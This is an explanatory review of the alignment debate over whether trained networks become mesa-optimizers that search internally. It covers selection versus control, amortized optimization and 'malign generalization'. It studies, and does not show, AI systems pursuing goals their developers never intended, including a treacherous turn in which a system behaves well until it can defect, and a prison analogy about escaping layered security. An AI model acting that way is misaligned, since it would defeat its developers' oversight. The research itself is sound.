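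A third assumption is that the search works equally well everywhere. One commenter objected that search generalizes only if a system can tell what its options are, what each would lead to and how good the results would be. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi, had the rules of the game built in, so its search could simulate the result of each move correctly. The developers who trained networks for *Dota 2* and *StarCraft* had no such simulator and did not use AlphaZero's approach. In the model, a search that uses a bad map delivers fewer than x bits in a new maze.

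### How far heuristics can go

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a network without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. The same commenter instead expected that, with enough capacity and training time, it would learn a very large bundle of heuristics that played well. The commenter thought AlphaZero would still be very good without its tree search. A coauthor replied that, as far as he knew, AlphaZero without tree search played at about the level of an International Master, the title below grandmaster, and that its network might already be doing some search internally. Both were speaking from memory in 2019, and playing strength could not have shown whether the network searched.

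Another reader proposed a game to show that some tasks do need search. In the one-player version, the player starts with a random string of text. Each turn, the player adds an A or a B to the end, and SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, then turns the result into a new string. The player wins if the first bit of the string is 1 after ten turns.

The scrambling leaves no known pattern for a heuristic to exploit. A player who chooses at random wins about half the time, and one who tries both options on the last turn wins about three times in four. A player who looks three turns ahead can choose among eight endings and loses only about once in 256 games. All of this improvement comes from computation during the game. Moves memorized in training would help only with starting strings that had appeared in training.

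The defender of heuristics conceded the point and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but could not yet define "realistic". Someone replied that machine learning is a realistic task and seems hard to do without search. The game shows that training can very strongly favor search on a task with no shortcuts. Most tasks that people care about have many shortcuts, and the toy model has no term for them.

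### The compression argument

A second argument for search is that training tends to favor simple models, and a search can be a short way to produce complicated behavior. This argument applies even when the environment does not vary. Hubinger and colleagues considered a task with only one maze. A network could memorize the route turn by turn, but the list of turns gets longer as the route does. A general program that reads a maze and finds a path through it has a fixed length. If the program takes 2,000 bits and every junction offers two passages, the list needs one bit per turn, so the program is shorter for any route with more than 2,000 junctions. Selection for short descriptions might then produce a network that can solve every maze, even though training contained only one.

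According to Hubinger and colleagues, training can favor simplicity in several ways. Developers may penalize large parameters or make parts of the network share parameters. Some architectures fit simple functions more readily even without a penalty. A network of limited size also has to compress what it learns to make the most of its capacity.

The maze example shows that a general method can be shorter than a memorized answer, but not that the general method will be a search. "Follow the left wall" is also general and is shorter than a planner. If it solves the training maze, selecting for brevity alone will favor it. The argument favors search only on tasks where every heuristic as short as a search fails.

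Whether training favors search also depends on what kind of simplicity it favors. Hubinger and colleagues thought mesa-optimizers were more plausible if the base optimizer looked for the shortest program that solved the task, but found it less clear how strongly realistic training would select for them. Evolution may have come closer to looking for the shortest program because it had to specify brains through DNA, a bottleneck that the paper calls an information funnel. Gradient descent has no such bottleneck, so it lacks a comparable pressure toward compression.

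The paper also suggests that training a network to predict people might lead it to search. Humans often optimize, so a system that can reason about them may have machinery it could reuse to do its own optimizing. A reader objected that the learned policy would then be using an optimizer without being one, which sounded more like a subagent. One author answered that the paper's example meant a network that imitates human judgment by becoming a human-like reasoner. He called the argument speculative even by the standards of the series. Another reader pointed out that being able to reason about photosynthesis does not enable a system to photosynthesize, but allowed that optimization might be different because it is so general.

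### Reachability and running time

Gradient descent can produce a mesa-optimizer only if it can reach one by small steps, each of which usually has to improve the score. It may fail to reach a planner that performs very well if all the networks with similar parameters perform badly. Hubinger and colleagues thought this could be a serious obstacle, because a large part of a search algorithm might have to be in place before it improves performance. For example, listing possible routes doesn't help a network that cannot compare them.

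*Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training* (2025) describes a similar limit on gradient descent, which settles in one local minimum and cannot explore other regions that may contain different solutions. The "search" in its title is the training process's search among possible models, not search inside a trained model. The limit is still relevant because a network that settles on good heuristics may never reach a better planner elsewhere. The paper's hypothesis is that an ideal learner with unlimited computation would list every model consistent with the data and choose the one most likely to generalize. The compression argument fits such a learner much better than it fits gradient descent.

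Training may reach some kinds of search more easily because even a partial version improves performance. In TreeQN, a tree one action deep already helped considerably, although the designers had built the tree in. An algorithm that repeatedly makes small corrections to an answer can also help after a single correction, so training can keep that step and add another. The set-up overhead in the toy model may therefore be large for a planner but small for a simple iterative method.

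Running time is another reason training may not favor search. The maze planner has to trace eight routes to get past three junctions, and more than a million to get past twenty. The wall-follower makes one decision at each junction. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expected a penalty on running time to discourage mesa-optimizers and a penalty on description length to encourage them. A time penalty favors heuristics worked out during training, which leave the network less to compute when it runs.

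They took this further in what they called a speculative conjecture about Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The conjecture is that, whatever the problem, neither the circuit that solves it with the fewest gates nor the one with the shortest chain of gates can be a mesa-optimizer. The scrambled-string game makes this doubtful, because the smallest circuit that wins reliably might well have to try out moves and compare the results.

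Hubinger and colleagues expected memory to favor mesa-optimization, because a network that can store intermediate results and return to them has more time to finish a search. They also expected larger and more flexible networks to favor it, because training can find a larger set of algorithms. Developers could make mesa-optimization less likely by training systems on narrow tasks or by building in a search, which makes a learned search less useful.

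### The case against selection for search

Ivan Vendrov disputed the compression argument in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022). He used "search" to mean a process that evaluates multiple candidates and returns the best one, which is close to the 2019 definition. He argued that people expect search programs because they confuse how humans write software with how gradient descent finds it.

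Programmers prefer short programs because their own time costs much more than a computer's. The usual measure of description length, Kolmogorov complexity, also doesn't count how long a program runs. Vendrov's example was bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. It may well be the shortest sorting program, but it is too slow to be useful for a long list. If computation were unlimited, a search with a simple objective would usually be the shortest solution to a problem.

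Deep learning starts from a fixed amount of computation. Vendrov imagined a network with at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Training looks for the parameters that give the best approximate answers within those limits. If the network searches, every candidate it evaluates uses computation that a better policy could have used. Vendrov thought gradient descent selected for short descriptions far too weakly, if at all, to offset that disadvantage. He expected training to produce something more like a diffuse bundle of heuristics.

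A fixed budget, unlike a penalty on running time, does not penalize a search that fits within it, and the network gains nothing by leaving computation unused. Whether training favors search then depends on whether heuristics could do more with the same resources, which varies by task. Vendrov accepted that training might well select for search where there are few regularities to exploit, as in randomized mazes. His argument is therefore compatible with the toy model in some environments, but he denied that simplicity gives search a general advantage.

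One commenter defended the link between training and short descriptions. Gradient descent starts from random parameter settings, and more of the possible settings may produce simple behaviors, so training would tend to find those behaviors without measuring description length. Vendrov replied that gradient descent favors functions with a low norm, a mathematical measure of size, and that a function with a low norm doesn't necessarily have a short description. He gave the example of a model that consists of a single square matrix, whose behavior generally can't be described by anything shorter than the matrix itself. The two did not agree on which account is true of neural networks, and the compression argument depends on the answer.

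Another commenter asked why the only options were pure search and no search, and expected networks to learn many heuristics and use them to search more efficiently. Vendrov agreed that there is a continuum. He would not call an algorithm very search-like if it took five steps of gradient descent before acting, because most of the optimization would have gone into setting up those steps. The 2019 definition does not require a minimum amount of search, so a system that Vendrov counted as evidence for his view could still be a mesa-optimizer.

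John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, responded that search can use heuristics that work for many kinds of problems and that it has a recursive structure. Vendrov conceded that general-purpose heuristics were a strong reason to expect something like an efficient route-finding algorithm inside trained networks. He thought the recursive structure helped only in networks with loops, and he still rejected the compression argument.

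Rohin Shah, the alignment researcher behind the Alignment Newsletter, had a similar objection about efficiency. A model cannot consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans one by one, heuristics take less computation than search, and training strongly favors efficiency. Shah also gave the prediction of mesa-optimizers a low prior probability because it is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, and he found the arguments for it too weak to change his mind much.

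That number rules out exhaustive search over plans, but not a search that uses heuristics to discard nearly all of them and compares the few that remain. AlphaZero evaluates tens of thousands of positions before a move, a tiny share of the possible continuations, and plays better with this search than without it. Shah's objection is stronger as an argument about how much the search contributes. If good heuristics account for almost all of the performance, the final comparison may add little, and training would then favor it only weakly.

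### Answers learned in advance

Beren Millidge looked at the same trade-off in terms of when a system does its optimizing. Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, which he wrote at that AI safety company, distinguishes two ways to get from a situation s to an answer. A direct optimizer works the answer out at run time:

answer(s) = argmax_y Score(s, y)

An amortized optimizer applies a function that training has already fitted to past problems and their solutions:

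answer(s) = g_φ(s), with the parameters φ fixed during training.

The word "amortized" refers to spreading the computation used in training over many uses. Suppose training takes a million units of computation, the trained network uses 10 units per maze, and a planner without training uses 1,000. After about 1,010 mazes, the network has used less computation in total, including training. A developer who expects billions of uses has a strong reason to do this computation in advance.

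A commenter illustrated the distinction with language models. Developers can have a model generate sixteen answers to each question and use the one that a separate scoring model rates highest, which is four bits of direct optimization. Or they can train the language model on those scores until its first answer is usually good. The sixteen-answer procedure is an optimizer in the 2019 sense but not a mesa-optimizer, because the comparison step came from developers rather than from training.

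Millidge considered nearly all contemporary machine learning to be amortized. In his terms, mesa-optimization occurs when amortized training creates a direct optimizer inside the network. He called this "definitely a possibility", since solving a problem directly may sometimes be the best way to produce the right output. He thought the main obstacle was that a powerful mesa-optimizer is hard to fit into a standard network's architecture. Direct optimizers usually repeat the same steps many times and branch into alternatives, but a standard network passes its input through a fixed number of layers once.

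One commenter replied that nobody knows what architecture direct optimization requires. The commenter argued that the idea that it needs loops comes mostly from graph-search algorithms, and that the space of networks without loops is "surprisingly large and rich". The same commenter said language models imitate goal-directed people so well that they probably do something close to search internally. Another reader answered that heuristics could produce the same behavior. Researchers have since examined trained networks for search, which provides more direct evidence than the models' imitation of people.

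Millidge also noted that a mesa-optimizer might form across several passes through a network. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and reads what it has written before it produces the next, so its output can act as working memory. He pointed out that scratch-pads, where a model writes down intermediate steps, exist for this purpose. A model that reasons at length before it answers is not limited to 50 sequential steps. The objections based on fixed computation are weaker for such models than for the networks Vendrov and Millidge mainly had in mind, although a model may still use the extra computation for something other than search.

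Another commenter thought Millidge had understated the problem by discussing mesa-optimizers only in a postscript. Developers who want general intelligence have reason to look for methods that make models optimize more at run time, so the present balance may not last. Millidge expected advanced systems to be hybrids that relied mostly on learned answers, but said he was highly uncertain.

### If "search" meant something looser

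Much of this disagreement depends on what "search" means. Replacing the word with "goal-directed computation at run time" would include systems that steer toward a result without comparing options.

The toy model would need almost no change. Its x is a number of bits, which measure how good a result is regardless of how a system reached it. A system that computed the right action in one step, or corrected its course by feedback, could supply x bits as well as a planner could. The assumption that f does not depend on N would still be a problem, perhaps a bigger one, because a general planner might work in many environments, while a thermostat's method of comparing two temperatures would not help in a maze.

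The compression argument would also still apply if the definition used a looser word than "search", and one of its weaknesses would largely disappear. The argument supports short, general procedures over long lists of memorized answers, and it would no longer require evidence that the procedure compares options. It would still require evidence that gradient descent favors short descriptions.

If the definition did not require search, Vendrov's argument would no longer apply, because he explicitly limited it to search. He allowed that gradient descent might select for control by feedback, goal-directed behavior and internal representations of outcomes. Shah's objection would also be much weaker, because the computationally demanding part of search is evaluating many options, and other goal-directed systems can avoid that. Some mechanisms would still be complicated algorithms that are hard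 to reach by small steps, but others might begin as a simple feedback rule and grow.

The doubts about architecture would still partly apply, since a system may need several steps to correct its course even if it never compares plans. But feedback from the environment can provide those steps without any loop inside the network.

The arguments for expecting mesa-optimizers mostly support a wider category than the 2019 definition describes, while the arguments against them mostly apply to search in the narrow sense. Someone could accept Vendrov's and Shah's objections in full and still expect training to produce systems that competently pursue goals. But widening the definition to include systems that do not rank their options by an objective leaves unexplained why those systems would keep pursuing the same goal in unfamiliar situations.

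## Steering without search

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency* with Garrabrant, objected to the search condition soon after the 2019 paper appeared. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), he argued that people use the word "optimizer" for two types of process, selection and control. The mesa-optimizer definition covers only selection, a choice he thought "isn't obviously right". He had no formal definition of the difference, so he explained it with examples.

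### Annealing and the heat-seeking missile

Demski's main example of selection is simulated annealing, a standard algorithm for problems with too many possible answers to check them all. The algorithm repeatedly constructs a candidate, such as one setting of a network's weights, and scores it. After many rounds it outputs a single choice. It can construct any candidate directly, and trying one doesn't change how good the next will be. Bad candidates along the way do no harm because only the output matters.

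His main example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which uses readings from its heat sensors to adjust the actuators (moving parts) that steer it. The missile flies only once, so it cannot try one path and then start again on another. Each adjustment affects where it ends up and which later adjustments are possible. It gets partial feedback during the flight, but the full outcome is known only at the end.

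Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power fits selection better than control. An annealing program has an explicit set of candidates and an explicit score, so anyone can compare its output with a random candidate. Making the same comparison for the missile requires imagining paths it did not fly. Suppose one in a million random sequences of fin movements would have hit the target, as would one in 360 fixed headings. The same hit then counts as about 20 bits by the first comparison and about 8.5 bits by the second, and nothing in the missile determines which is correct. The objective can be uncertain too, because a controller need not represent one.

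Demski tried several ways to distinguish selection from control more sharply and found exceptions to each. Selection usually gets accurate feedback on every option, but gradient descent works with imperfect feedback, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. In control, earlier choices usually change what later ones can achieve. This isn't true of playing a row of slot machines with fixed but unknown odds, but Demski still called it a control problem because the player keeps the result of every pull.

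He came closest with the idea that only the end result matters in selection, whereas each result matters as it comes in control. His counterexample was evolution, which he considered obviously a selection process even though it never stops to deliver a final answer. One reader doubted that evolution was selection at all, because earlier organisms make up much of the environment in which later ones are tested.

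### From a bottle cap to a chess program

Demski then asked at what point a powerful control process becomes an agent, and went through five systems.

| System | Senses and corrects | Represents a target | Models its surroundings | Compares options | Optimizer in the 2019 sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Usually | No | No | No |
| Plant | Yes | Not apparently | Not apparently | No | No |
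| Guided missile | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bottle cap has no meaningful sensors or actuators and does one job in a very predictable way. The definition excludes it, and Demski agreed that nobody needs to worry about bottle caps.

A thermostat measures the temperature and corrects it when it differs from a target. Actual thermostats store the target, but a similar system with many sensors and many kinds of correction could work without storing it in any single part. The definition excludes thermostats because they don't compare alternatives. This seems right for a household thermostat, but mainly because the device can do so little. The definition would also exclude a far more powerful feedback system if it didn't compare alternatives.

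Demski described plants as very complex thermostats. They have no apparent target, yet they achieve complicated goals in complicated environments. The 2019 definition excludes them by design, because they only carry out heuristics that evolution selected. This sets them apart from people, but a gardener fighting bindweed still has good reason to ask what it grows toward and what will stop it.

The guided missile is the hardest case. It may track its target with a simple model of the world and then calculate its course with a formula, though Demski said he wasn't sure actual missiles work this way. If they do, they explicitly reason about how to achieve an objective represented in a world model, but they have no goal in the paper's sense because they don't search.

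A simplified calculation shows how little separates such a missile from an optimizer. Suppose the missile flies at 500 meters per second and an aircraft is crossing its line of sight at a right angle at 200. To hit the aircraft, the missile has to aim ahead of it by an angle θ at which its own sideways speed matches the aircraft's:

500 sin θ = 200, so θ ≈ 23.6°.

The missile can repeat this calculation whenever the aircraft turns. A second missile could simulate 360 headings, one degree apart, and choose the one with the smallest predicted miss, which would be 24°. The two missiles' headings would be within half a degree of each other, but only the second missile is an optimizer under the definition.

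This answer looks wrong for the purposes of the 2019 paper, which was written to compare a system's own objective with the one its developers intended. That comparison makes sense for both missiles. If training had produced the first missile and its stored target were "the hottest thing in view", it would steer just as competently toward a flare. A defender of the definition could reply that the second missile, like the maze planner, is easier to redirect, because its owner only has to change how it scores its options. But the first missile pursues whatever position its model records for the target, so changing that record would redirect it too.

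The definition classifies the chess program correctly. Playing chess is a control problem because every move affects the result of the game, but the program chooses each move by examining many possible moves. Demski thought that the program was clearly agent-like, but that systems become agent-like at some point before this stage. He did not claim that his distinction was the only correct one. He wanted researchers to study the cases separately and ask what each means for safety.

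### Selection and control inside each other

The chess program is a controller with a selection process inside. Demski called this the best known way to build very powerful controllers. Such a system searches for good plans in a model of its environment. It does well as a selector if it finds plans that score high in the model, but it does well as a controller only if those plans work in the real environment. If the model is wrong, the system can succeed completely as a selector and still fail as a controller.

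Selection can also produce a controller. For example, engineers may train a network to steer a robot by running it many times in a physics simulation. Evolution produced plants in a similar way, but in the real world. Gradient descent produces a controller whenever it trains a network to act in a robot or a game, whether or not the network searches.

A search can even contain a controller. If testing a candidate takes a lot of computation, the algorithm has to choose carefully what to test next, and it cannot recover the computation it has used. Some algorithms therefore build a model of which candidates are likely to score well. In principle, an algorithm could plan its next test by running another search on that model.

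Because selection and control are so entangled, Demski suggested that they may be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object. A chess program looks like a controller to someone who wants to know whether it will beat a human opponent, and like a selector to someone studying its search through possible moves. Mikulik endorsed this reading, matching the selection view to the mesa-objective and the control view to the behavioral objective.

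This reading doesn't fit easily with the 2019 paper, which treats being an optimizer as a fact about a system's internal structure. The two missiles suggest that there is such a fact, since only one of them simulates 360 headings, whether an analyst describes them from inside or outside. Whether that fact is the important one may depend on the analyst.

### Searching a model and searching the world

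John Wentworth proposed a related distinction in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, between searching the world itself and searching a model of it. He imagined someone looking through a pile of rocks for the heaviest one that weighs no more than a reference weight. The person could search the pile directly by comparing each rock with the reference on a balance, throwing away any that are too heavy, and comparing the others with the best rock so far. Or they could weigh everything first, enter the numbers in a spreadsheet and run the same algorithm on this model of the pile, though they would still have to go back and find the right rock.

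Wentworth argued that people who separate selection from control usually mean to separate systems that search a model from systems that operate directly in the world. An objective set of alternatives exists only in a model, because only one course of events actually happens. He put route-planning software and human planning in the first group, and thermostats, heat-seeking missiles and water flowing downhill in the second. Demski called evolution selection, but it doesn't fit Wentworth's first group because it tests real organisms instead of searching a model.

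A model takes work to build but can be reused. Once the weights are in a spreadsheet, they can also be used to find the heaviest rock, or a set of rocks that together weigh ten kilograms. Wentworth suggested that systems that search a model seem more powerful, and more like agents, because they can collect information before it is clear what it will be needed for. Searching the world directly, however, requires fewer assumptions. A spreadsheet can contain a bad measurement or a mislabeled rock, but a balance gives the right answer even if nobody knows what any rock weighs.

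Several readers doubted that the distinction is sharp. One pointed out that a model is also a physical thing, so the two searches differ only in where they store information. Another said that a model helps only with questions its maker anticipated. For example, a list of the rocks' weights is useless for finding the most beautiful one. A third imagined a missile that follows GPS until it is close to its target and then switches to its sensors.

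Demski's missile fits neither of Wentworth's groups, because it has a model but does not search it. It still gets some of the benefit Wentworth described, since changing the target recorded in the model changes where the missile goes. A model can therefore help a system pursue new targets without comparing plans.

### Could a controller do a complicated job?

Mikulik and Demski discussed how far controllers can go without search. Mikulik tentatively expected selectors to be more coherent on unfamiliar inputs. He also expected controllers to be enough for tasks with simple solutions, and search to become more necessary as tasks became more complicated. He admitted the evidence was unclear. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, DeepMind's *StarCraft* player, did well in fairly complex games with no search built in. They might have been searching with their recurrence, the memory a network passes from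 one step to the next, but he doubted it.

He thought the missile was too easy a case. He asked Demski to imagine one that has to find a good target in an area on its own and choose a path that avoids countermeasures. He would be "somewhat surprised" if formulas without search could represent the best policy for that. Demski agreed that he might be right but called it extremely unclear, partly because neither of them could say what counts as search. Demski gave the example of the fast Fourier transform, a sophisticated method for splitting a signal into its frequencies. If it isn't search, then sophisticated computation can do a lot without search.

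Another reader of the essay, with a background in control engineering, thought people turn to search only when they have not worked out a problem. For example, no schedule of switching a heater on and off will heat a hot tub from 60 to 102 degrees Fahrenheit better than leaving it on until the water is warm. Demski replied that search also needs a good understanding of the problem, and works best in games such as chess, where the rules are perfectly known. Chess supports his point, because people know all its rules but still have no formula for the best move.

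However, Mikulik's argument only concerns the best policy for a task. Training often produces a policy that is good but not optimal, and a suboptimal controller can still be dangerous.

The exchange also covered whether training would find such controllers. Demski noted that the compression argument for mesa-optimizers doesn't apply to controllers in general. A controller could, for example, consist of thousands of separate feedback rules. But he thought controllers like the missile could be simple, because they need only a model, a target and a way to calculate the action.

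He added that a safety method that limits computation might miss systems that steer without search. The first missile does one calculation where the second simulates 360 flights, so a penalty on running time would remove the second and favor the first. The two are equally accurate, so if both had the wrong target, the penalty would have achieved nothing. Demski also said that nobody knew of a computational limit that would eliminate mesa-optimizers.

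The same problem affects the conjecture that the smallest circuit for a task never contains a mesa-optimizer. Demski at first thought such a circuit would memorize the results of a search instead of running it, which could be just as concerning because the behavior would be the same. A commenter corrected him, pointing out that a circuit can simulate a program that runs for T steps with only slightly more than T gates, while a table of answers for every n-bit input needs about 2ⁿ entries. Memorizing therefore gives a smaller circuit only if the search takes more than roughly 2ⁿ steps.

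### Mesa-controllers and learning with frozen weights

In a 2020 post about mesa-search and mesa-control, Demski applied his distinction to trained networks. A mesa-searcher runs an internal search for ways to achieve an objective, as the 2019 definition requires. A mesa-controller is a learned system that effectively steers toward an objective by any means. It may use feedback, as a thermostat does, or it may have memorized effective actions. Mesa-searchers are therefore one kind of mesa-controller.

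He was responding to *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, an online discussion of research on agents that seem to learn after training has ended. In that research, reinforcement learning had trained a recurrent network on many slot-machine problems, each with different odds. Its weights then stayed fixed, but it still improved while working on a new problem, first trying the machines and then settling on the best one. It stored information from earlier tries in its activations, the temporary numbers that pass through a network as it runs.

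Demski took this as a sign that training had produced a second learning algorithm inside the network. He found that more worrying than a collection of thermostat-like rules, because a learning algorithm can adapt to new situations and find new strategies. To explain why training would duplicate its own work, he suggested that the inner algorithm might give itself faster feedback when rewards are rare, or adjust better to the situation than the outer one. Hubinger offered a simpler reason. Training can update the network only after the network has acted, so if good actions depend on information from the current problem, the network has to handle that information itself.

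Rohin Shah didn't think the result was surprising. A network that plays the video game *Pong* moves the paddle based on where the ball is, and a network that plays slot machines chooses based on which ones have paid out. Both are ordinary policies that respond to observations. Shah considered the experiment roughly zero evidence for mesa-optimization if the term means that the weights encode a search algorithm. Demski accepted much of this. He had not read the paper closely, and he revised his post to say that the result provided only a little evidence. Thinking the question through still made him expect inner alignment problems more often than before.

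Demski also asked why people saw mesa-optimization in these agents but rarely in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which also improved at a task after seeing a few examples with its weights fixed. He thought it was "completely spurious" to see a text predictor as more harmless than an agent that collects rewards. GPT-3 also has no recurrence, so at each step it has to reconstruct what it has learned from the text so far. Demski argued that this shouldn't be a reason to treat it differently if it achieves the same results.

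One commenter tested this with a game in which a player picks a secret number, announces a scrambled version of it and must later reveal the original. A recurrent network can remember the number, but a network that sees only the announcement would have to unscramble it, which is not feasible. The commenter conceded that the difference disappears if the text includes the random bits used to choose the number. Someone else thought the practical difference was that GPT-3 does not control its history the way a recurrent network controls its memory. That is less true of a model that writes out long reasoning.

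Demski did not claim that a model that improves from examples must be running a learning algorithm. Suppose a model predicts the weather in a place where rain usually lasts for several days. After one rainy day it will predict another, and after three it may give rain an even higher probability. It may only be applying a fixed statistical pattern, even though it seems to be learning about rain. If the patterns themselves keep changing, the model has to adapt to so many that it starts to resemble a general learning algorithm. GPT-3 may also only seem to learn arithmetic from a few worked examples, when it can already do arithmetic and the examples just help it recognize what the text is about.

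Demski wanted to reserve "mesa-learner" for systems with a general learning algorithm, but he had no idea whether the slot-machine agents qualified. An agent's behavior alone is weak evidence of whether it has such an algorithm. Zewe's *Solving a machine-learning mystery* reported later MIT research, which found that networks similar to large language models can contain smaller linear models in their hidden layers and train them on a new task. This makes a learner inside a network more plausible, but learning is not necessarily a search over plans. A commenter in the Botvinick discussion would not normally call even a slot-machine algorithm that updates its estimates "search", and wondered whether the distinction between mesa-search and mesa-control is very meaningful.

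### What this means for safety

In a later post, *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski argued that the most useful definition of a mesa-optimizer would not require search. He reasoned that a searcher and a controller that are equally effective are equally concerning, because the consequences are the same. If controllers turn out to be less dangerous in practice, he thought, that would only make them easier to guard against and would not be a reason to leave them out of the inner alignment problem.

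Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that nearly any highly competent policy would count as a mesa-controller. A commenter suggested using the term "competent policy" instead. Demski then added the condition that the system must not be totally myopic, which roughly means that it must do more than give the best answer to the current question. A totally myopic question-answering system might answer badly, but it would not systematically steer the world. Demski was not sure how to define "totally myopic", so the boundary of his wider category was also vague.

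A harder objection is that it is unclear why training would make a controller good at pursuing a wrong goal, one that was never rewarded. Demski answered that realistic controllers, unlike lookup tables, compress what they have learned into shorter rules, which can steer toward a different outcome in new situations. A controller may also store its goal separately from its knowledge of the world and combine the two by calculation, as the missile does. Training could then improve the controller's score by adding to its knowledge while leaving a wrong goal in place.

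In 2019, Demski thought a controller without search might be severely misaligned but would not plan a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it has an opportunity to do otherwise. By the later post, he thought a separate goal and world model provided a critical ingredient for such deception, even without search.

He also gave the best argument against his own broad definition. A system that doesn't represent a goal may pick up a bad habit in training, but there is little reason to expect its other habits to serve the same wrong goal. By this argument, the plant and the missile should be classified differently, but the 2019 definition excludes both because neither searches.

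*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* criticizes the conclusion, drawn by some readers of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, that no inner alignment problem should arise where the paper's assumptions fail. The post treats the paper's arguments as illustrations of how the problem could arise. To show that a trained system is safe, researchers would therefore have to argue not only that training will not produce a searcher, but also that it will not produce a system that pursues the wrong target by formula or feedback.

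## Harmful generalization without search, and the case of humans

Matthew Barnett argued in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019) that humans, the best-known example of a mesa-optimizer, don't fit the definition. He had designed a test environment for misaligned mesa-optimizers, and he argued that a simple network trained in it could, without doing any search, fail in the way *Risks from Learned Optimization* warned about.

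### Do humans fit the definition?

According to Barnett, most human optimization is implicit. When people walk around, look for food, talk to each other or work at a job, they don't usually list their possible actions and score each one. He suspected that the brain considers at most three or four alternatives before acting. If so, heuristics account for most of the optimization, because they determine which alternatives come to mind.

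To illustrate his point in bits, suppose a cook knows 4,096 recipes and makes the best one for the occasion. Choosing it takes 12 bits of optimization. If the cook remembers the four best candidates and compares only those, the comparison contributes 2 bits and memory contributes the other 10.

Considering only a few options doesn't exclude humans from the definition, which sets no minimum number. Barnett's argument depends more on the requirement that the objective be explicit. He saw little reason to think that the brain compares these options against an explicit objective function.

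Wei Dai, who had made an early version of the evolutionary argument in 2003, asked what Barnett meant by "explicit". The connections in a neural network can encode an objective, and Dai wondered whether Barnett counted only objectives written in symbols. Barnett replied that information is explicit if someone could extract it easily, and predicted that extracting any coherent reward function from a human brain would be very difficult. The 2019 definition doesn't include this condition. If it did, whether a system has an explicit objective would depend partly on how good researchers' tools are.

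Barnett also distinguished two reasons for calling something an optimizer. People may know that it searches internally and outputs the highest-ranked option, or they may not know how it works and have no better description than "it is optimizing some goal." He thought that humans are optimizers only in the second, weaker sense, and that a better understanding of the brain would replace this description with a more detailed one. In his thought experiment, evolution tries to keep humans loyal to genetic fitness, and it would make predictable errors about them if it assumed that they maximize some fixed quantity.

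Dai mainly objected that some human planning obviously fits the definition. He argued that the September 11 attackers must have searched through possible plans for ones that served their objective, and he asked for examples of people who were highly dangerous without having done this. Barnett agreed that someone who lists every option in a spreadsheet with its cost and picks the cheapest is an optimizer, and that terrorist organizations may deliberate in a similar way. He said he had been talking about more typical behavior, but in that answer he didn't give an example of the kind Dai had asked for.

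Another commenter gave the example of a person trying to get out of debt, who explicitly optimizes some of the time. The commenter then asked Barnett to imagine designing a prison for three inmates.

| Prisoner | Time spent on escape | Escape risk |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Every free moment, and everything else she does serves the same end | Very high |
| Bob | One hour a day: half of it watching guards and exploring, half of it planning | Very high |
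| Carol | None, though she would walk out through an open door | Low |

Bob spends 23 hours a day much as Carol does, reading, exercising and making friends. A psychologist would say that he resembles Carol and that Alice is very strange, but a prison architect has to treat Bob like Alice. Suppose the prison has five layers of security, each 90 percent reliable. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all five fail at once is 0.1 to the fifth power, or one in 100,000. Carol can escape only if that happens by chance. Alice and Bob would look for a way to make all five fail together, so the calculation doesn't apply to them. Alice would find a good plan sooner, but the commenter thought she and Bob differed only in degree.

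The commenter concluded that the important question is whether explicit optimization for a misaligned goal explains any non-negligible part of a system's behavior, even if it doesn't explain all of it. This is a good answer to Barnett's observation that people rarely optimize explicitly, and it fits the wording of the definition, which doesn't require a system to search all the time. It is a weaker answer to his doubt about whether there is an explicit objective, because the example assumes that Bob has one.

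Hubinger took a position between the two. In *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, Mikulik asked him whether he used "mesa-optimizer" in the paper's strict sense or for anything that optimizes in the way a human does. Hubinger said he definitely meant the strict sense. He wasn't sure whether humans met it, but would probably say they "do count but are fairly non-central". He probably wouldn't count a bundle of heuristics unless they guided a planning process.

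### Chests and keys

The second part of Barnett's objection uses an environment of his own, a maze where the agent's task is to open chests, which requires keys. He imagined a small feedforward network, which has no loops or memory, trained in this maze by reinforcement learning. "Go to the nearest key" is a good proxy for the reward, so the network might learn to output whichever move brings it closer to that key.

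Suppose each key opens one chest, and every training maze has three keys and ten chests. Keys are scarce, so an agent that always heads for the nearest key and opens the chests it passes will do well. Developers then put it in mazes with ten keys and three chests. Three keys are now enough, but the agent keeps collecting the other seven while chests stay closed.

An observer might conclude that the agent is searching for ways to get more keys. Barnett pointed out that a much simpler process could produce the same behavior, in which the agent moves toward a key if one is in sight and otherwise follows the wall. The only selection he could find in such a network is its final step, which picks the move with the highest output. Barnett considered the agent a perfectly legitimate example of an inner alignment failure, although the paper applies that term only to mesa-optimizers.

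He had also proposed a test for agents trained in the environment. Researchers would hand-code two agents, one that collects keys as well as possible and one that opens chests as well as possible, and see which one the trained agent resembles. A match with the key collector would be, in his words, "striking evidence of misalignment". But the match wouldn't show whether the network searches, because a planner with a mesa-objective of collecting keys would behave the same way.

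Before Barnett published his objection, Mikulik had made a related point about the environment. He thought a successful demonstration would be exciting as a case of inner alignment failure, but not necessarily an example of a mesa-optimizer. If the agent's policy was very simple, he wasn't sure key collecting would be enough evidence of one. Shah asked why the distinction mattered. He thought the argument for risk requires only that a system's capabilities carry over to new situations while its objective does not, and he didn't see what internal search added.

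### Malign generalization

Barnett proposed replacing talk of mesa-optimizers with talk of "malign generalization". This happens when a system trained on one objective does something else in deployment, with results so bad that its developers would have preferred it to fail completely. The definition compares the system's behavior with complete failure and doesn't refer to anything inside the system. For example, a robot generalizes malignly if, in an unfamiliar building, it keeps working skillfully toward a result much worse than doing nothing. If it just stops moving, it has generalized badly but not malignly.

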